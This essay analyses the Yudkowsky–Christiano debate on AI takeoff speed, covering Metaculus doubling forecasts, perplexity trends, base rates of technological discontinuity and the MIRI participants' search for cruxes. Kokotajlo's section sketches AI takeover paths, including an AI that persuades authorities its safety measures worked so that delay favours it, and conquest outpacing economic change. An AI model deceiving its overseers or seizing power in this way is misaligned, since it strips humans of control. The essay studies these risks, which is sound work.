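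Alexander then imagines Christiano arguing that AI research combines human and AI labour. As the AI improves, each breakthrough needs fewer human hours. Before that number reaches zero it will have fallen to 0.001, so the last step hardly matters. Alexander imagines Yudkowsky replying that no AI can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. Alexander rejects this because he would bet that in some labs interns do much of the work but still need the professor for some problems. Yudkowsky could also say that AI will pass through the intermediate levels in hours or days. Alexander doesn't believe that either, because Codex had probably made AI research a little easier and superintelligence was not a few days away.

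Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky has to assume a landscape full of gaps. He thinks such a specific prediction needs evidence, and he doesn't see it. In his analogy, someone who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau needs a positive reason to believe in a huge cliff just out of view. Even three earlier cliffs wouldn't be reason enough to expect the biggest one yet in the next mile.

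The image is good, but it makes Yudkowsky's claim harder to defend than necessary. If there were three cliffs in the last thousand miles, the chance of one in the next mile is only about 0.3%, but the chance of at least one in the next 300 miles is about 59%. Yudkowsky only has to claim that there is a cliff somewhere before the end, not that it is close. Alexander's stronger objection is to ask why this cliff should be bigger than all the others.

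### The Penn Treebank exchange

In November 2021 Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, posted a graph in the LessWrong comments showing how well successive language models had done on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. GPT-3 was only about one or two years ahead of the existing trend. Barnett didn't find that very impressive, though Yudkowsky had treated the GPT models as a surprise.

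The score on the graph was perplexity. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … up to p_N, its perplexity is:

perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / N)

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. GPT-2 scored 35.8, so its predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 36 equally likely words.

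Barnett suggested that GPT-3 had impressed people because OpenAI was good at marketing, but withdrew the word "marketing" after Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, pointed out that the company had only posted a paper. Gwern's essay on the *scaling hypothesis* describes what the graph did not show. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2, and could do arithmetic, translate into English and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without being trained for those tasks.

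Gwern had two objections to the graph. One was that a trend continues only because somebody finds the next technique. Each technique follows an S-curve, improving quickly and then levelling off, and the long straight line consists of many such curves stacked on one another. AlphaGo may have continued a trend, but the older search methods behind that trend had stagnated. Alexander admits he may not fully understand this, and illustrates it with technology profits, which first came from personal computers and later from smartphones. He thinks Gwern has a good point but that it doesn't refute Christiano's position. That seems right, since, as Barnett argued in the thread, if the gradualist view is that trends generally continue, a trend that continued is evidence for it.

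The other objection does more damage. Nothing about the score tells you what a model can do. Gwern put it in bits per character, a related measure, and said that a model might be useful at 0.80, largely useless at 0.90 and a laughable toy at 0.95. At five and a half characters per word, those figures correspond to perplexities of roughly 21, 31 and 37. Nobody looking at the line could have said where on it arithmetic would appear. Alexander restates this with an imaginary AI whose perplexity falls by one point a year. At 80 it is useless, and at 79 it can take over the world. (He also asks when an AI will reach a perplexity of 0.62, which is impossible, and presumably means bits per character.)

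Gwern's explanation was that the overall score averages over hundreds or thousands of separate abilities. If one of a thousand suddenly appears, the average barely moves. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly when a task has many steps. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. As a model's accuracy on each step rises evenly from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, its success rate on the whole task goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. Another commenter added that laboratories increase the size of their models in big jumps, so an ability that grows smoothly with size can be absent from one model and half mastered in the next. The commenter said this happened with arithmetic in GPT-3.

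A comment under Alexander's essay gives an example of how unpredictable this can be. The commenter had tried to get GPT-2 to write poetry, and thought it couldn't rhyme because it was too small and dumb. In fact, the models read text in chunks of several letters, which hides how words sound and how numbers divide into digits. Nobody had foreseen the effect on rhyme or arithmetic. A large enough model can compensate for such a flaw by memorising, so someone who only adds computing power may unlock an ability without knowing that anything had been blocking it.

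Yudkowsky took up Gwern's argument. He compared gradualism to a shell game in which abilities jump around on the surface, and someone points to a smooth line underneath and then tells everybody to expect smooth abilities. Christiano called this "totally bogus". He said he was happy to predict jobs, revenue or any benchmark in use, and that Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones.

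The thread continued after Alexander's excerpts end. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to predict milestones and headlines for the next five years. He said he had kept thinking of asking this during their dialogue but hadn't because it seemed so unfair. Someone else suggested that Yudkowsky pick a measurable ability that people care about and bet that it would improve suddenly. One candidate was Google's measure of whether a chatbot's replies are sensible and specific, but in Google's results, scores rose almost linearly as perplexity fell.

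The chatbot measure supports Christiano's view, and arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's. Barnett found it a bit suspicious that the abilities said to improve suddenly were always hard to measure, though arithmetic is easy to measure. Gwern asked who had predicted in 2018 which abilities would appear at which model size. Barnett knew of nobody who had, and of nobody on Christiano's side who had called GPT-3's abilities unlikely. Without forecasts from either side, GPT-3 can't be strong evidence against either of them.

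Commenters on Alexander's essay had the same argument about AlphaGo. One was willing to believe that progress had looked continuous if you measured only Go, only inside DeepMind's London headquarters, and only over four of the 54 years of computer Go. The commenter thought this showed why Christiano's perspective was useless, since afterwards one can always find some group, period or measure that gives a straight line. Another concluded that gradual work inside a company looks instantaneous to the public on the day the champion loses. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a slow takeoff will give the world warning. Christiano would presumably reply that a whole economy doubling in size is much harder to hide than a Go program.

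### "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally"

Under the heading "And The Winner Is…", Alexander writes "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". "Absolutely" refers to the level of opinion and "directionally" to how it had moved. Forecasters on Metaculus still thought Christiano's slow takeoff more likely than not, though a little less so than before the debate, and Harth's survey had also moved towards Yudkowsky. Alexander is reporting what people believed, and he gives no ruling of his own on who was right. A reader could easily mistake the line for a ruling in Christiano's favour, because "absolutely" sounds emphatic and most of Alexander's remarks along the way favour Christiano.

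Alexander's verdict doesn't quite fit the survey either. He calls its results similar to those from Metaculus, but only the direction of the shift was similar. Harth's respondents moved toward Yudkowsky and also ended up, on average, on his side, so only the Metaculus results support "Paul absolutely".

Some commenters thought the debate was not worth judging. One didn't believe that world output would ever double in four years or in one, and complained that a debate between an extreme position and a "hyper-extreme" one makes the extreme one look moderate. Another compared the two men to doctors asked to diagnose cancer from a photo of a small lump, and said that a sensible doctor would order tests rather than speculate about how the disease would progress. Others replied that nobody knew what the tests would be. Someone else answered with a parody that mocked scientists for noticing how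 uranium interacts with neutrons and writing to the president about bombs that nobody had built. A critic objected that it is easy to pick the one alarm that turned out to be justified. That is true, but it doesn't justify assuming that AI is harmless.

### Why a gradual world may not be safer

Alexander gives the last word to Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon. Arnold thinks some people nod along with Christiano because a world with a gradual takeoff sounds rosier, and they can imagine themselves doing useful things in it without having a plan for the hard problems.

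Arnold finds that world potentially more frightening. Some researchers hope to prevent catastrophe by a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. Such an act is easier to plan if the world will have changed little by the time anyone carries it out, but in a smooth takeoff, surprising changes keep altering which actions are possible. "Dumb, boring" AI systems could also run amok and kill everyone before any AI starts improving itself. Arnold admits that this danger feels easier to reason about and maybe to solve, though it may not be. People who solved it would still face self-improving AI afterwards, and would die if they had no plan for that.

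Alexander advises preparing for both fast and slow takeoff. He thinks the field lacks ideas more than it lacks other resources, so anyone with a good idea for either case should pursue it. In his view, people should worry about which case is more likely only in the few places where preparing for one comes at the expense of the other.

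## Forecasting questions as a scoreboard

Alexander based "Paul absolutely" on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities for future events into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The question he used, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018), is Christiano's doubling test almost word for word. It opened on 29 March 2018, about a month after Christiano's essay came out. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander put the community prediction at 69% in early April 2022, after it fell about 4% following the debate.

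The Metaculus community prediction has fallen much further since Alexander's essay. It was 57% around the turn of 2024–25, with the middle half of forecasts between 43% and 67%, and still 57% in late October 2025, when 222 people had made forecasts. This drop was about three times the one he attributed to the debate, and it left the forecasters only slightly on Christiano's side.

### Whether the debate moved the forecasters

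MIRI began publishing the logs in November 2021 and Alexander wrote in April 2022, so "after the debate" covers more than four months of other AI news. Alexander mentions one item, an AI that reinvented the nerve agent VX within six hours when asked to invent superweapons. News can move Metaculus forecasts a long way. In May 2022, when DeepMind announced Gato, a single program that could do many different tasks, the site's median date for AGI came forward by about a decade. A four-point change on one question is small by comparison.

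If forecasts in 2022 were spread about as widely as they were three years later, the shift would have required only roughly 18 of 222 people to move from above the median to well below it. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the number could have been smaller.

Alexander's guess is still reasonable. Metaculus users overlap heavily with the effective altruism community, where the logs circulated, and Harth's respondents moved in the same direction. However, many of those users already knew the arguments. The debate probably caused some of the fall, but there is no way to tell how much without a comparable group of forecasters who missed it.

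### Three figures that don't fit together

Two other Metaculus questions help in interpreting the 57%. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked for the chance of any such doubling before 2050. Three days after Alexander's essay, another question opened on a variant that Christiano had mentioned alongside his main test, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). In late October 2025 the figures were:

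| Question | Community prediction | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | 57% | 222 |
| Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | 61% | 45 |
| Any four-year doubling before 2050 | 43% | 92 |

If output doubles within one year, it will also have doubled over the four years containing that year, unless it fell sharply in the other three. The 43% probability of a four-year doubling therefore includes both slow and fast takeoffs. Metaculus's doubling test is due to resolve on 1 January 2050. If a Yes requires a four-year doubling by then, its probability can't be higher than 43%, but forecasters gave it 57%.

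The likeliest explanation is that people treat the doubling test as conditional. They assume that output will double very quickly at some point, and estimate the chance that the slower doubling comes first. The two figures can then be multiplied:

slow takeoff by 2050 = 0.43 × 0.57 ≈ 25%

fast takeoff by 2050 = 0.43 × 0.43 ≈ 18%

neither by 2050 = 57%

(The last figure is also 57% by coincidence.) On this reading, the forecasters favoured Christiano over Yudkowsky by about four to three, but thought it more likely than not that neither kind of growth in output would happen before 2050. Alexander's 69% should be read the same way, and was probably never a 69% chance that the world would see a slow takeoff.

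The 43% estimate is also unstable. In December 2024, the same Metaculus question stood at 34.4% with 91 forecasters. The estimate then rose by almost nine points while the number of forecasters rose by one, so existing users must have changed their forecasts, or the weights must have shifted as old forecasts aged. The middle half of the December forecasts ran from 5% to 50%, and with opinions that far apart, a few people can move the median a lot. Using 34.4% instead of 43% lowers the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 from 25% to about 20%.

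Whether the 61% is further support for Christiano depends on what "before" means. In the earlier example, which passes the doubling test, an economy's growth rate doubles every year from 4% to 128%. Its output first doubles within two years when growth is 32% and then 64%. Over the eight years before those two, output grows by a factor of only 1.6, so the economy fails if the eight-year doubling has to end before the two-year doubling begins. If the eight-year doubling only has to end in an earlier year than the two-year one does, the economy barely passes, because output grows by a factor of 2.01 over the eight years ending with 32% growth. With only 45 forecasters and two readings that give opposite answers, the four-point difference from the main question means very little.

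Other Metaculus forecasts fit the 43% better. In October 2025, the median forecast date for the first year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30% was January 2055. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters gave a 58% chance that output would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. Many of them evidently thought AI could match people without output growing that fast, a possibility the two debaters hardly discussed.

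### Forecasts that nobody can collect on

Alexander says the two views are hard to test because the worlds they predict "look the same until you are dead". This is a bigger problem for a forecasting site than for a conversation, because a site rewards only the forecasts it can score.

Suppose a forecaster gives probability *s* to a slow takeoff, *f* to a fast takeoff that leaves people alive to settle the question, and the rest to a fast takeoff that kills everyone. Under a logarithmic score, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of:

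s × ln(p) + f × ln(1 − p)

Cases where the question never resolves don't affect a forecaster's score, so the best forecast is s / (s + f), where s is the probability of a slow takeoff and f is the probability of a fast one with survivors. Someone who gives 5% to a slow takeoff, 5% to a fast one with survivors and 90% to extinction would score best by entering 50%, which looks undecided on the site even though that person is 95% sure Christiano is wrong.

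A slow takeoff can still end in extinction, but by then the four-year doubling will be complete and the question can resolve in Christiano's favour. The error can therefore only push the community prediction above what forecasters believe. The size of the gap depends on how many forecasters expect extinction and how many care about their scores when the reward may be decades away.

At least one person reasoned this way when LessWrong users answered a set of AI forecasting questions, including the doubling test, in November 2020. This person put a lot of probability on AI killing everyone before output rose that fast, so they treated the questions about output as conditional on their being wrong about this.

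### How many things have to go right

A reader commenting on the 14 September log wrote that Christiano gave 70% to a slow takeoff and 30% to a fast one, and that Kokotajlo gave the reverse, then asked where Yudkowsky stood. Rob Bensinger answered from his own understanding of Yudkowsky's views, warning that he probably had details wrong. He thought Yudkowsky would give far less than 30% to a slow takeoff, as the doubling test defines it, because so many things would have to happen together.

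AI capable of doubling the economy must be possible before the AI that ends the world. Superintelligence must not arrive within four years, either from that AI or by another route. Researchers must choose to build the economically useful kind first, businesses must then apply it across many industries, and regulators must let them. The reader found this convincing and revised the estimate for Yudkowsky to 5% slow, 80% fast and 15% something else.

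The 5% is a reader's guess, but Yudkowsky had called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first. He also complained of the "extra burdensome assumptions" needed to get from better AI to a doubled economy.

If the six conditions were independent, an 80% chance each would give 26% overall, and 60% each would give less than 5%. Reaching Christiano's 70% would take about 94% each. But they aren't independent, because if Christiano's argument from incentives is right, the conditions about researchers and businesses largely follow from the technical one. A list like this can also make almost anything look unlikely. A fast takeoff, for example, needs AI that earns little until just before it becomes overwhelming, regulators who hold it back in every large country, and no rival who profits from a weaker version. The conditions about time weaken Christiano's position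 most, since four years is a long gap to maintain if AI is improving quickly.

### Output and the point of no return

Kokotajlo had argued before the debate that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He wrote that people worried about AI should care instead about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. Better AI leads to both faster growth and that point, but through different abilities and after different delays. He thought anyone who expects the two to arrive together should have to show why.

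He gave several ways in which the point of no return could come years earlier. Automating an economy takes AI that is cheaper than human workers, while a single AI costing a million dollars a day might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. Conquest can also be faster than bringing new products to market, which takes factories, testing and customers. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. In a cold war, governments might keep their best systems off the market. An AI might not have to seize anything if it could persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid, because delay would then work in its favor.

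Kokotajlo's historical example was European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, though on his graph world output didn't clearly speed up until the nineteenth century. A commenter replied that growth was already extraordinary by then. Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and the same rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have multiplied the population by about 4,000. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

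He also described a case in which the test gives the opposite error. A government requisitions the country's computing centres and produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but far too expensive to transform the economy. Output therefore goes on to double over four years, and the takeoff counts as slow under the test, even though the struggle for control ended earlier.

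Kokotajlo wanted to call a takeoff slow to the extent that smaller failures come before the catastrophic ones, powerful AI systems differ, many projects have them, people are alarmed, and the world has already become strange. This is closer to what readers of the debate cared about, but it would be very hard to resolve on Metaculus. His own forecast depended on the definition. He gave fast takeoff 70% in the intuitive sense and about 85% by the doubling test, for Bensinger's reasons.

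There are also statistical objections. One commenter pointed out that output is a sum over a basket of goods. If AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper and the rest stays the same, the cost of the whole falls to 55%, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys 2.0 times as much, so two very different levels of technology give nearly the same output figure.

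Recovery from a disaster could also settle the question without AI. If a war halved world output and peace restored it within four years, that would count as a doubling. One forecaster in 2020 thought this was the most likely way for world output to double next. A question can easily avoid this problem by comparing output with its highest level in any earlier year, as some on Metaculus do. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) concerns the gap between AGI and the first year in which output is 25% above every previous year. The median was 3.96 years with 63 forecasters, and 3.35 years in July 2026 with 69. The title doesn't make clear which event comes first if the number is positive. The natural reading is that AGI does, since in October 2025 forecasters expected transformative AI in 2042 and the first year of 30% growth in 2055. If so, the forecasters agree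 with Kokotajlo at least on the order of events.

Another approach is to ask about AI progress itself. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot survey of experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked whether AI doing AI research would triple the growth of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and about effects such as energy use. Earlier work often measured such gains by perplexity, which doesn't capture improvements developers make after the initial training. METR instead used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the relative economic value of different models. A panel's opinion is harder to check than an output figure, but the survey's question is much closer to what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

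### Gradual AI, sudden output

A LessWrong writer suggested that AI could improve exactly as gradually as Christiano expects and the takeoff could still count as fast. While AI is a small part of the economy, even very rapid growth in AI barely affects total growth. By the time the effect is noticeable, AI may be about to take over the whole economy.

Christiano answered with a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 1, because a year later AI output is 3 and the total has gone from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output is 1/81, so the total rises from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output pushes the increase past a full doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

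If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people, and total output goes from 1.5 to 3. In the four years before that, total output grew by only about 50%, or 70% if human output grows 3% a year. The takeoff is therefore fast, even though AI output grew smoothly throughout.

Christiano thought AI output was more than tripling each year, but expected several things to slow the takeoff. The main one was that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. The LessWrong writer found his account plausible and agreed that it would basically count as a slow takeoff. Another commenter thought the gain from working together was small enough to ignore, and named this as a crux. Christiano also expected the answer to depend on how statisticians value AI research. He would have preferred to use the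 valuations of "alien accountants" looking at Earth, and thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely by that measure.

In the same comment, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by the doubling test, to 40–50%, from 30% when he wrote "Takeoff Speeds". Nearly all of that probability was in scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. His probability for the abrupt scenarios Yudkowsky had in mind had kept falling and was below 10%.

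This undermines the scoreboard more than any of the other objections. On Metaculus, Christiano's change of mind would look like a move of 10 to 20 points towards Yudkowsky, even though he had moved further away from him. The community's fall from 69% to 57% is much like the change in Christiano's own numbers, and may have the same explanation. His comment came later, so it can't explain the four points lost by April 2022, but it does show that such a fall needn't mean what Alexander suggested, that people were "won over to Eliezer's point of view".

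### Jumps in fifty older technologies

The speakers in a later log repeatedly mentioned a 5% chance of a big discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump well beyond the earlier trend. In the comments, the forecaster Nuño Sempere cited his own survey of 50 technologies, from aviation to roller coasters. He had marked where each had plausibly had a discontinuity and counted 12 big ones, or 24%. These included nuclear weapons, the printing press, cheap aluminium, radar and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.

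The ratings are one person's quick judgements. Sempere first explained the printing press as Europeans applying a Chinese technique to a simpler alphabet, then marked this as probably wrong after someone objected that Gutenberg's method of casting type had no Chinese precedent. But he did try to choose his technologies without looking for jumps. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, studied 38 trends more carefully and found ten large and robust discontinuities, but warned against treating that as a base rate because they had looked for trends likely to contain them.

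Rohin Shah thought 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a technology's history. He went much lower for AI, for four reasons:

- The debate is about a jump near human-level intelligence. If a technology's development has five stages and a jump is equally likely in each, 24% overall leaves about 5% for any one stage.
- Researchers have worked on AI for 60 years, with a great deal of effort, so they have probably found most of the easy large gains.
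- Nuclear weapons and spaceflight came from physics that might have warned people of a jump in advance. Shah saw nothing comparable in AI, though he suspected this might be hindsight.
- The jump Yudkowsky expects is far bigger than the ones on the list. Shah compared it to a world in which the first weapon able to destroy a city also destroys the Earth.

Together these would have taken him well below 5%, if he had ignored the chance that his whole way of thinking was mistaken.

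He also went through Sempere's 12 cases, admitting he knew little about most of them. Cars became much quicker to make under Ford, but few people had tried to speed up production before then. The kind of transistor on the list was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. The Wright brothers' aeroplane appeared suddenly, but it had little effect on anything people cared about at the time. The cases he found most relevant to AI were nuclear weapons, printing, probably aluminium and perhaps rockets. Those four cases out of 50 give a rate of 8%, before his other reductions.

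Shah's point about timing is the strongest. His third reason is weaker, because Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence is itself the new physics, different in kind from what present systems do. Shah recognised this and said it felt close to a crux, but he wasn't convinced.

None of this gives odds on the doubling test. World output didn't double within four years with any of the 50 technologies, so we can't tell from the list whether a four-year or a one-year doubling would come first. Shah treated the two questions separately, giving more probability to a one-year doubling arriving before a four-year one than to a world that looks much like today's until everyone suddenly dies.

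## Whether the debate found the crux: the participants' post-mortem and other summaries

Shah had said that one question felt close to a crux for him, namely whether general intelligence differs in kind from what present AI systems do. A crux is a disputed claim that people could not change their minds about without also changing their conclusion. Finding one for takeoff would have made the 2021 MIRI conversations worth the effort even if neither side conceded anything. Readers could ask about this in MIRI's question thread of March 2022, where Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, was among the speakers who answered. Much of the thread is about why the speakers had found it so hard to follow one another.

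### Ngo's diagnosis

A long exchange in the thread began with a passage Ngo had written about his own debate with Yudkowsky on how hard alignment is. Ngo didn't find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he thought they were too weak to support everything Yudkowsky built on them. He felt that whenever the two tried to discuss AI directly, they ran into their different attitudes towards high-level abstractions, which are hard to pin down and even harder to resolve. He saw the same obstacle in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson.

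These abstractions include recursive self-improvement and what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism, which means choosing actions by working out where they will lead. According to one reader's wiki page on the MIRI conversations, Yudkowsky defends both as useful descriptions of the real world, while Ngo thinks they are wrong or at least much messier to apply than Yudkowsky believes. The two also drew different lessons from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky thought his argument had been correct but about a different subject, because Hanson's position failed for more mundane reasons than Yudkowsky had expected. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had misjudged how neatly his abstractions fit reality.

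In a public exchange in November 2021, Ngo asked for an impressive prediction that Yudkowsky had made in advance from his theory, so that he could tell whether the theory was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. If the investor George Soros tells you that some event follows from his theory of reflexivity, you can't check the claim unless you understand the theory yourself, and Ngo felt he was in that position with consequentialism. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was applying the wrong standard. To him, it was like asking Newton to prove that calculus is powerful mathematics, instead of checking whether the planets move as his equations describe. Ngo agreed about calculus, because its use in mechanics is so well defined that it leaves little room for confusion. But he thought evolution was a better comparison, since people who extend it to human culture can easily get muddled.

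Ngo's request was reasonable, because a listener who can't inspect a theory has to judge it by its results. Christiano had asked for much the same thing on 14 September.

Ngo's diagnosis fits the takeoff debate less well than it fits his own debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued from an abstraction, the critical threshold. But Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version usually comes first is just as general, and he applied it to cases ranging from ships to chess engines. Both men relied on a broad pattern and disagreed about which one AI would follow.

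Ngo expected further debate to run into the same obstacle. He proposed that people engaging with Yudkowsky's worldview should learn to think within it well enough to derive his conclusions themselves. They might then find new ways to explain those conclusions, which could lead to clearer disagreements about AI itself. Deriving a conclusion tests understanding better than paraphrasing it, because it requires knowing which steps the conclusion depends on. But people who spend months thinking in Yudkowsky's terms may come to find his conclusions natural without having tested them.

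Soares noticed in a later log that each side had trouble applying the other's model. Yudkowsky and Bensinger didn't know how to apply gradualism without making bad predictions about Steve Jobs. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy didn't know how to apply Yudkowsky's view without making bad predictions about ordinary startups.

### One expected future or many

Vaniver, the LessWrong commenter who had quoted Ngo's diagnosis, often felt that everything Yudkowsky said came from a single coherent picture of the world, while other people seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd". In the terms used in the logs, Yudkowsky was describing his "mainline", the course of events he actually expected, and the others were listing possibilities.

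Vaniver's example came from the debate with Ngo, where Yudkowsky had contrasted the sentences in books of political history with the ones people produce when they imagine future politicians handling a problem well. As Vaniver read the log, Yudkowsky was describing what he expected governments to do, while Ngo was being optimistic to balance Yudkowsky's pessimism, without claiming that he expected things to go that well. To explain the contrast, Vaniver suggested that other people might have equally complete pictures but express them less well, that they might really think differently, or that Yudkowsky's coherence might be an illusion produced by his confidence that narrow models apply broadly.

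Ngo replied that other people will look vague in this way both to someone who knows more about the subject than they do and to someone who is overconfident about it. You therefore can't tell from the impression which of the two you are. He had also argued that Yudkowsky's picture of political history would leave out "and then we survived the cold war", which did happen.

He added that the roles seemed reversed when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast machine learning over the next decade. Christiano had a detailed picture, and Yudkowsky wouldn't commit himself. Vaniver thought the cases were similar but distinct, because Yudkowsky was admitting that he had no special knowledge of the near future, whereas the optimists were claiming that things could go well and then struggling to describe how.

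Christiano disputed Vaniver's description of people like him. He said he had a complete mental universe too, and that it let him answer many more questions than Yudkowsky could, by giving probabilities where Yudkowsky would say that the future is hard to predict. He doubted that "mainline" was a useful concept except in unusual cases. He also distrusted neat stories that explain everything, often even in hindsight.

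Shah's answer was similar. When he said "maybe X happens", he meant that X happens in a non-trivial share of the futures he considered possible, and this spread of futures was his complete picture. He understood a mainline to be a confident view of one future, in which the answers to many questions are consistent with each other and each have a probability above 50%. He had such a view about whether the pavement gets wet when it rains, but couldn't see why anyone should have one about something as uncertain as AI. He thought an ideal reasoner keeps a list of hypotheses and adjusts the weight on each as evidence comes in, and that someone who keeps only one hypothesis will do badly.

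Arithmetic supports Shah's view. A forecaster can be fairly confident about each part of a story and still be almost certain that the whole story won't happen. If a forecaster's answers to ten independent questions about AI are each 70% likely to be right, the probability that all ten are right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

Soares thought Shah was defending himself against the wrong criticism. He agreed that people can keep several scenarios in mind and speak about them in probabilities. But people often handle a large number of scenarios by describing their properties, which makes it easy to lose track of which properties are incompatible. Soares compared this to someone who thinks about numbers as even or odd and then claims to be picturing a number that is both. The remedy is to produce at least one complete example with all the properties at once, rather than separate examples such as 14 for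 even and 7 for odd. In his view, almost nobody visibly tries to do this when describing futures in which AGI goes well.

Another participant quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who used to build an imaginary object as mathematicians told him the conditions of a theorem, then check the theorem against it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described the same habit in engineering terms. Finding one system that meets every condition, even an improbable system, proves that the conditions are consistent, and looking at that system shows what they leave open.

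Shah agreed that this was very useful, but he wouldn't have called it mainline prediction. Vaniver then said that a mainline only needed to be more likely than any other scenario, and that its probability could be far below 50%. A startup founder's plan is helpful in the same way, even though events will almost certainly not follow it exactly. Shah said that by this definition, he had been speaking from his mainline at some points in his own conversation with Yudkowsky. Almost everywhere else that he described a world, it was one of the ten he considered most likely.

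Much of this dispute was therefore about a word. Soares's request for concrete examples is still a good one, but Christiano had largely met it on takeoff by describing a sequence of ever shorter doublings and which industries would grow first. The request is a stronger challenge to hopeful accounts of alignment, which were Soares's target. He asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a story in which things go well, with as many implausibly concrete details as they liked. Shah linked to one he had written a couple of years earlier. A reader objected that it seemed to depend on a miracle, in which people work out how to align AI just in time. Shah fully agreed that his document didn't address that argument. He said he hadn't brought the document up before because the disagreement seemed to be much more about the mechanisms underlying intelligence, which it barely discussed.

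### Whether vague descriptions favour optimists

In the last log, Yudkowsky had given a reason why concrete examples matter so much. He said any consistent story about underlying mechanisms will be less optimistic than a forecast that freely combines desirable features. A person who describes a future AI only in general terms can imagine it designing molecular machines when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is.

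Shah thought this was true but too weak to matter. Someone who freely combined the most optimistic features would conclude that there was almost no danger, and he thought there was much more than that. In the MIRI thread, Vaniver and Shah tried to work out whether reasoning from general features makes people more optimistic at all.

Vaniver discussed even and odd numbers. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so multiplying the probabilities as if the two properties were independent gives a 25% chance that a number is both. The right answer is zero. Shah replied that the same method gives too low an answer for numbers that are even and divisible by 4. Multiplying one half by one quarter gives 12.5%, but every number divisible by 4 is even, so the right answer is 25%.

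The general rule for any two properties A and B is:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

With two properties at 50% each, the true probability of having both can be anything from 0 to 50%, and multiplying gives 25%, the midpoint. With ten properties at 50% each, the range is the same, but multiplying gives about 0.1%. For a list this long, multiplying can overstate the probability by at most about 0.1 percentage points, but can understate it by almost 50.

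The same caution applies to Bensinger's list of conditions for a slow takeoff, whose items aren't independent either.

Vaniver's example was meat grown in bioreactors. According to the analysis Vaniver had read, larger reactors do better on some criteria and smaller ones on others, yet forecasts assume progress on all of them together. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2 at a high level. People had listed the abilities it would need, such as planning at several levels, coordinating with teammates and coping with hidden information, and had thought it very unlikely that any one algorithm would have them all. But a standard training method with a few adjustments was enough. Shah concluded that the direction of the error depends on whether the features tend to occur together, so he saw no reason to expect a bias towards optimism.

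Vaniver's stronger argument was that a person who searches through many possible solutions and counts each as a separate chance will end up too hopeful. Suppose ten alignment schemes all depend on the same fact about AI, which has a 10% chance of being true. If you treat the schemes as independent, you get a chance of about 65% that at least one works (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but the real chance is at most 10%. Shah agreed that this would be a systematic error, but said he didn't reason that way.

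By then the argument was about Shah's own thinking, which probability theory can't settle. Vaniver thought Yudkowsky suspected almost everyone of this bias until they showed otherwise. Raymond Arnold described an acquaintance who kept accusing him of a particular bias. Arnold had examined his own thinking, found good reasons for his opinion and dismissed the accusation. Only later did he realise that he had both the good reasons and the bias.

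### Strong regularities

Christiano suggested another explanation for why the speakers kept misunderstanding each other, though he called it rambling speculation. In his account, Yudkowsky believes that certain strong regularities should hold in every possible future. When somebody describes a hopeful world, Yudkowsky looks for the feature that breaks one of these regularities and objects to it. The other person hears only that one detail of the story is unlikely, and the objection seems to miss the point because everyone already agrees that any particular detailed story is unlikely.

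Christiano gave slow takeoff a 70% probability when he wrote "Takeoff Speeds". That 70% could be made up of 1,000 detailed stories, each with a probability of 0.07%. If Yudkowsky is right that AI can't spend years transforming the economy without going on to superintelligence, all 1,000 stories fail for the same reason. But if he raises this against a single story, Christiano can reasonably answer that he has 999 others. Asking both men to describe their mainline scenarios wouldn't help, as Christiano pointed out, because any single scenario is improbable on either view.

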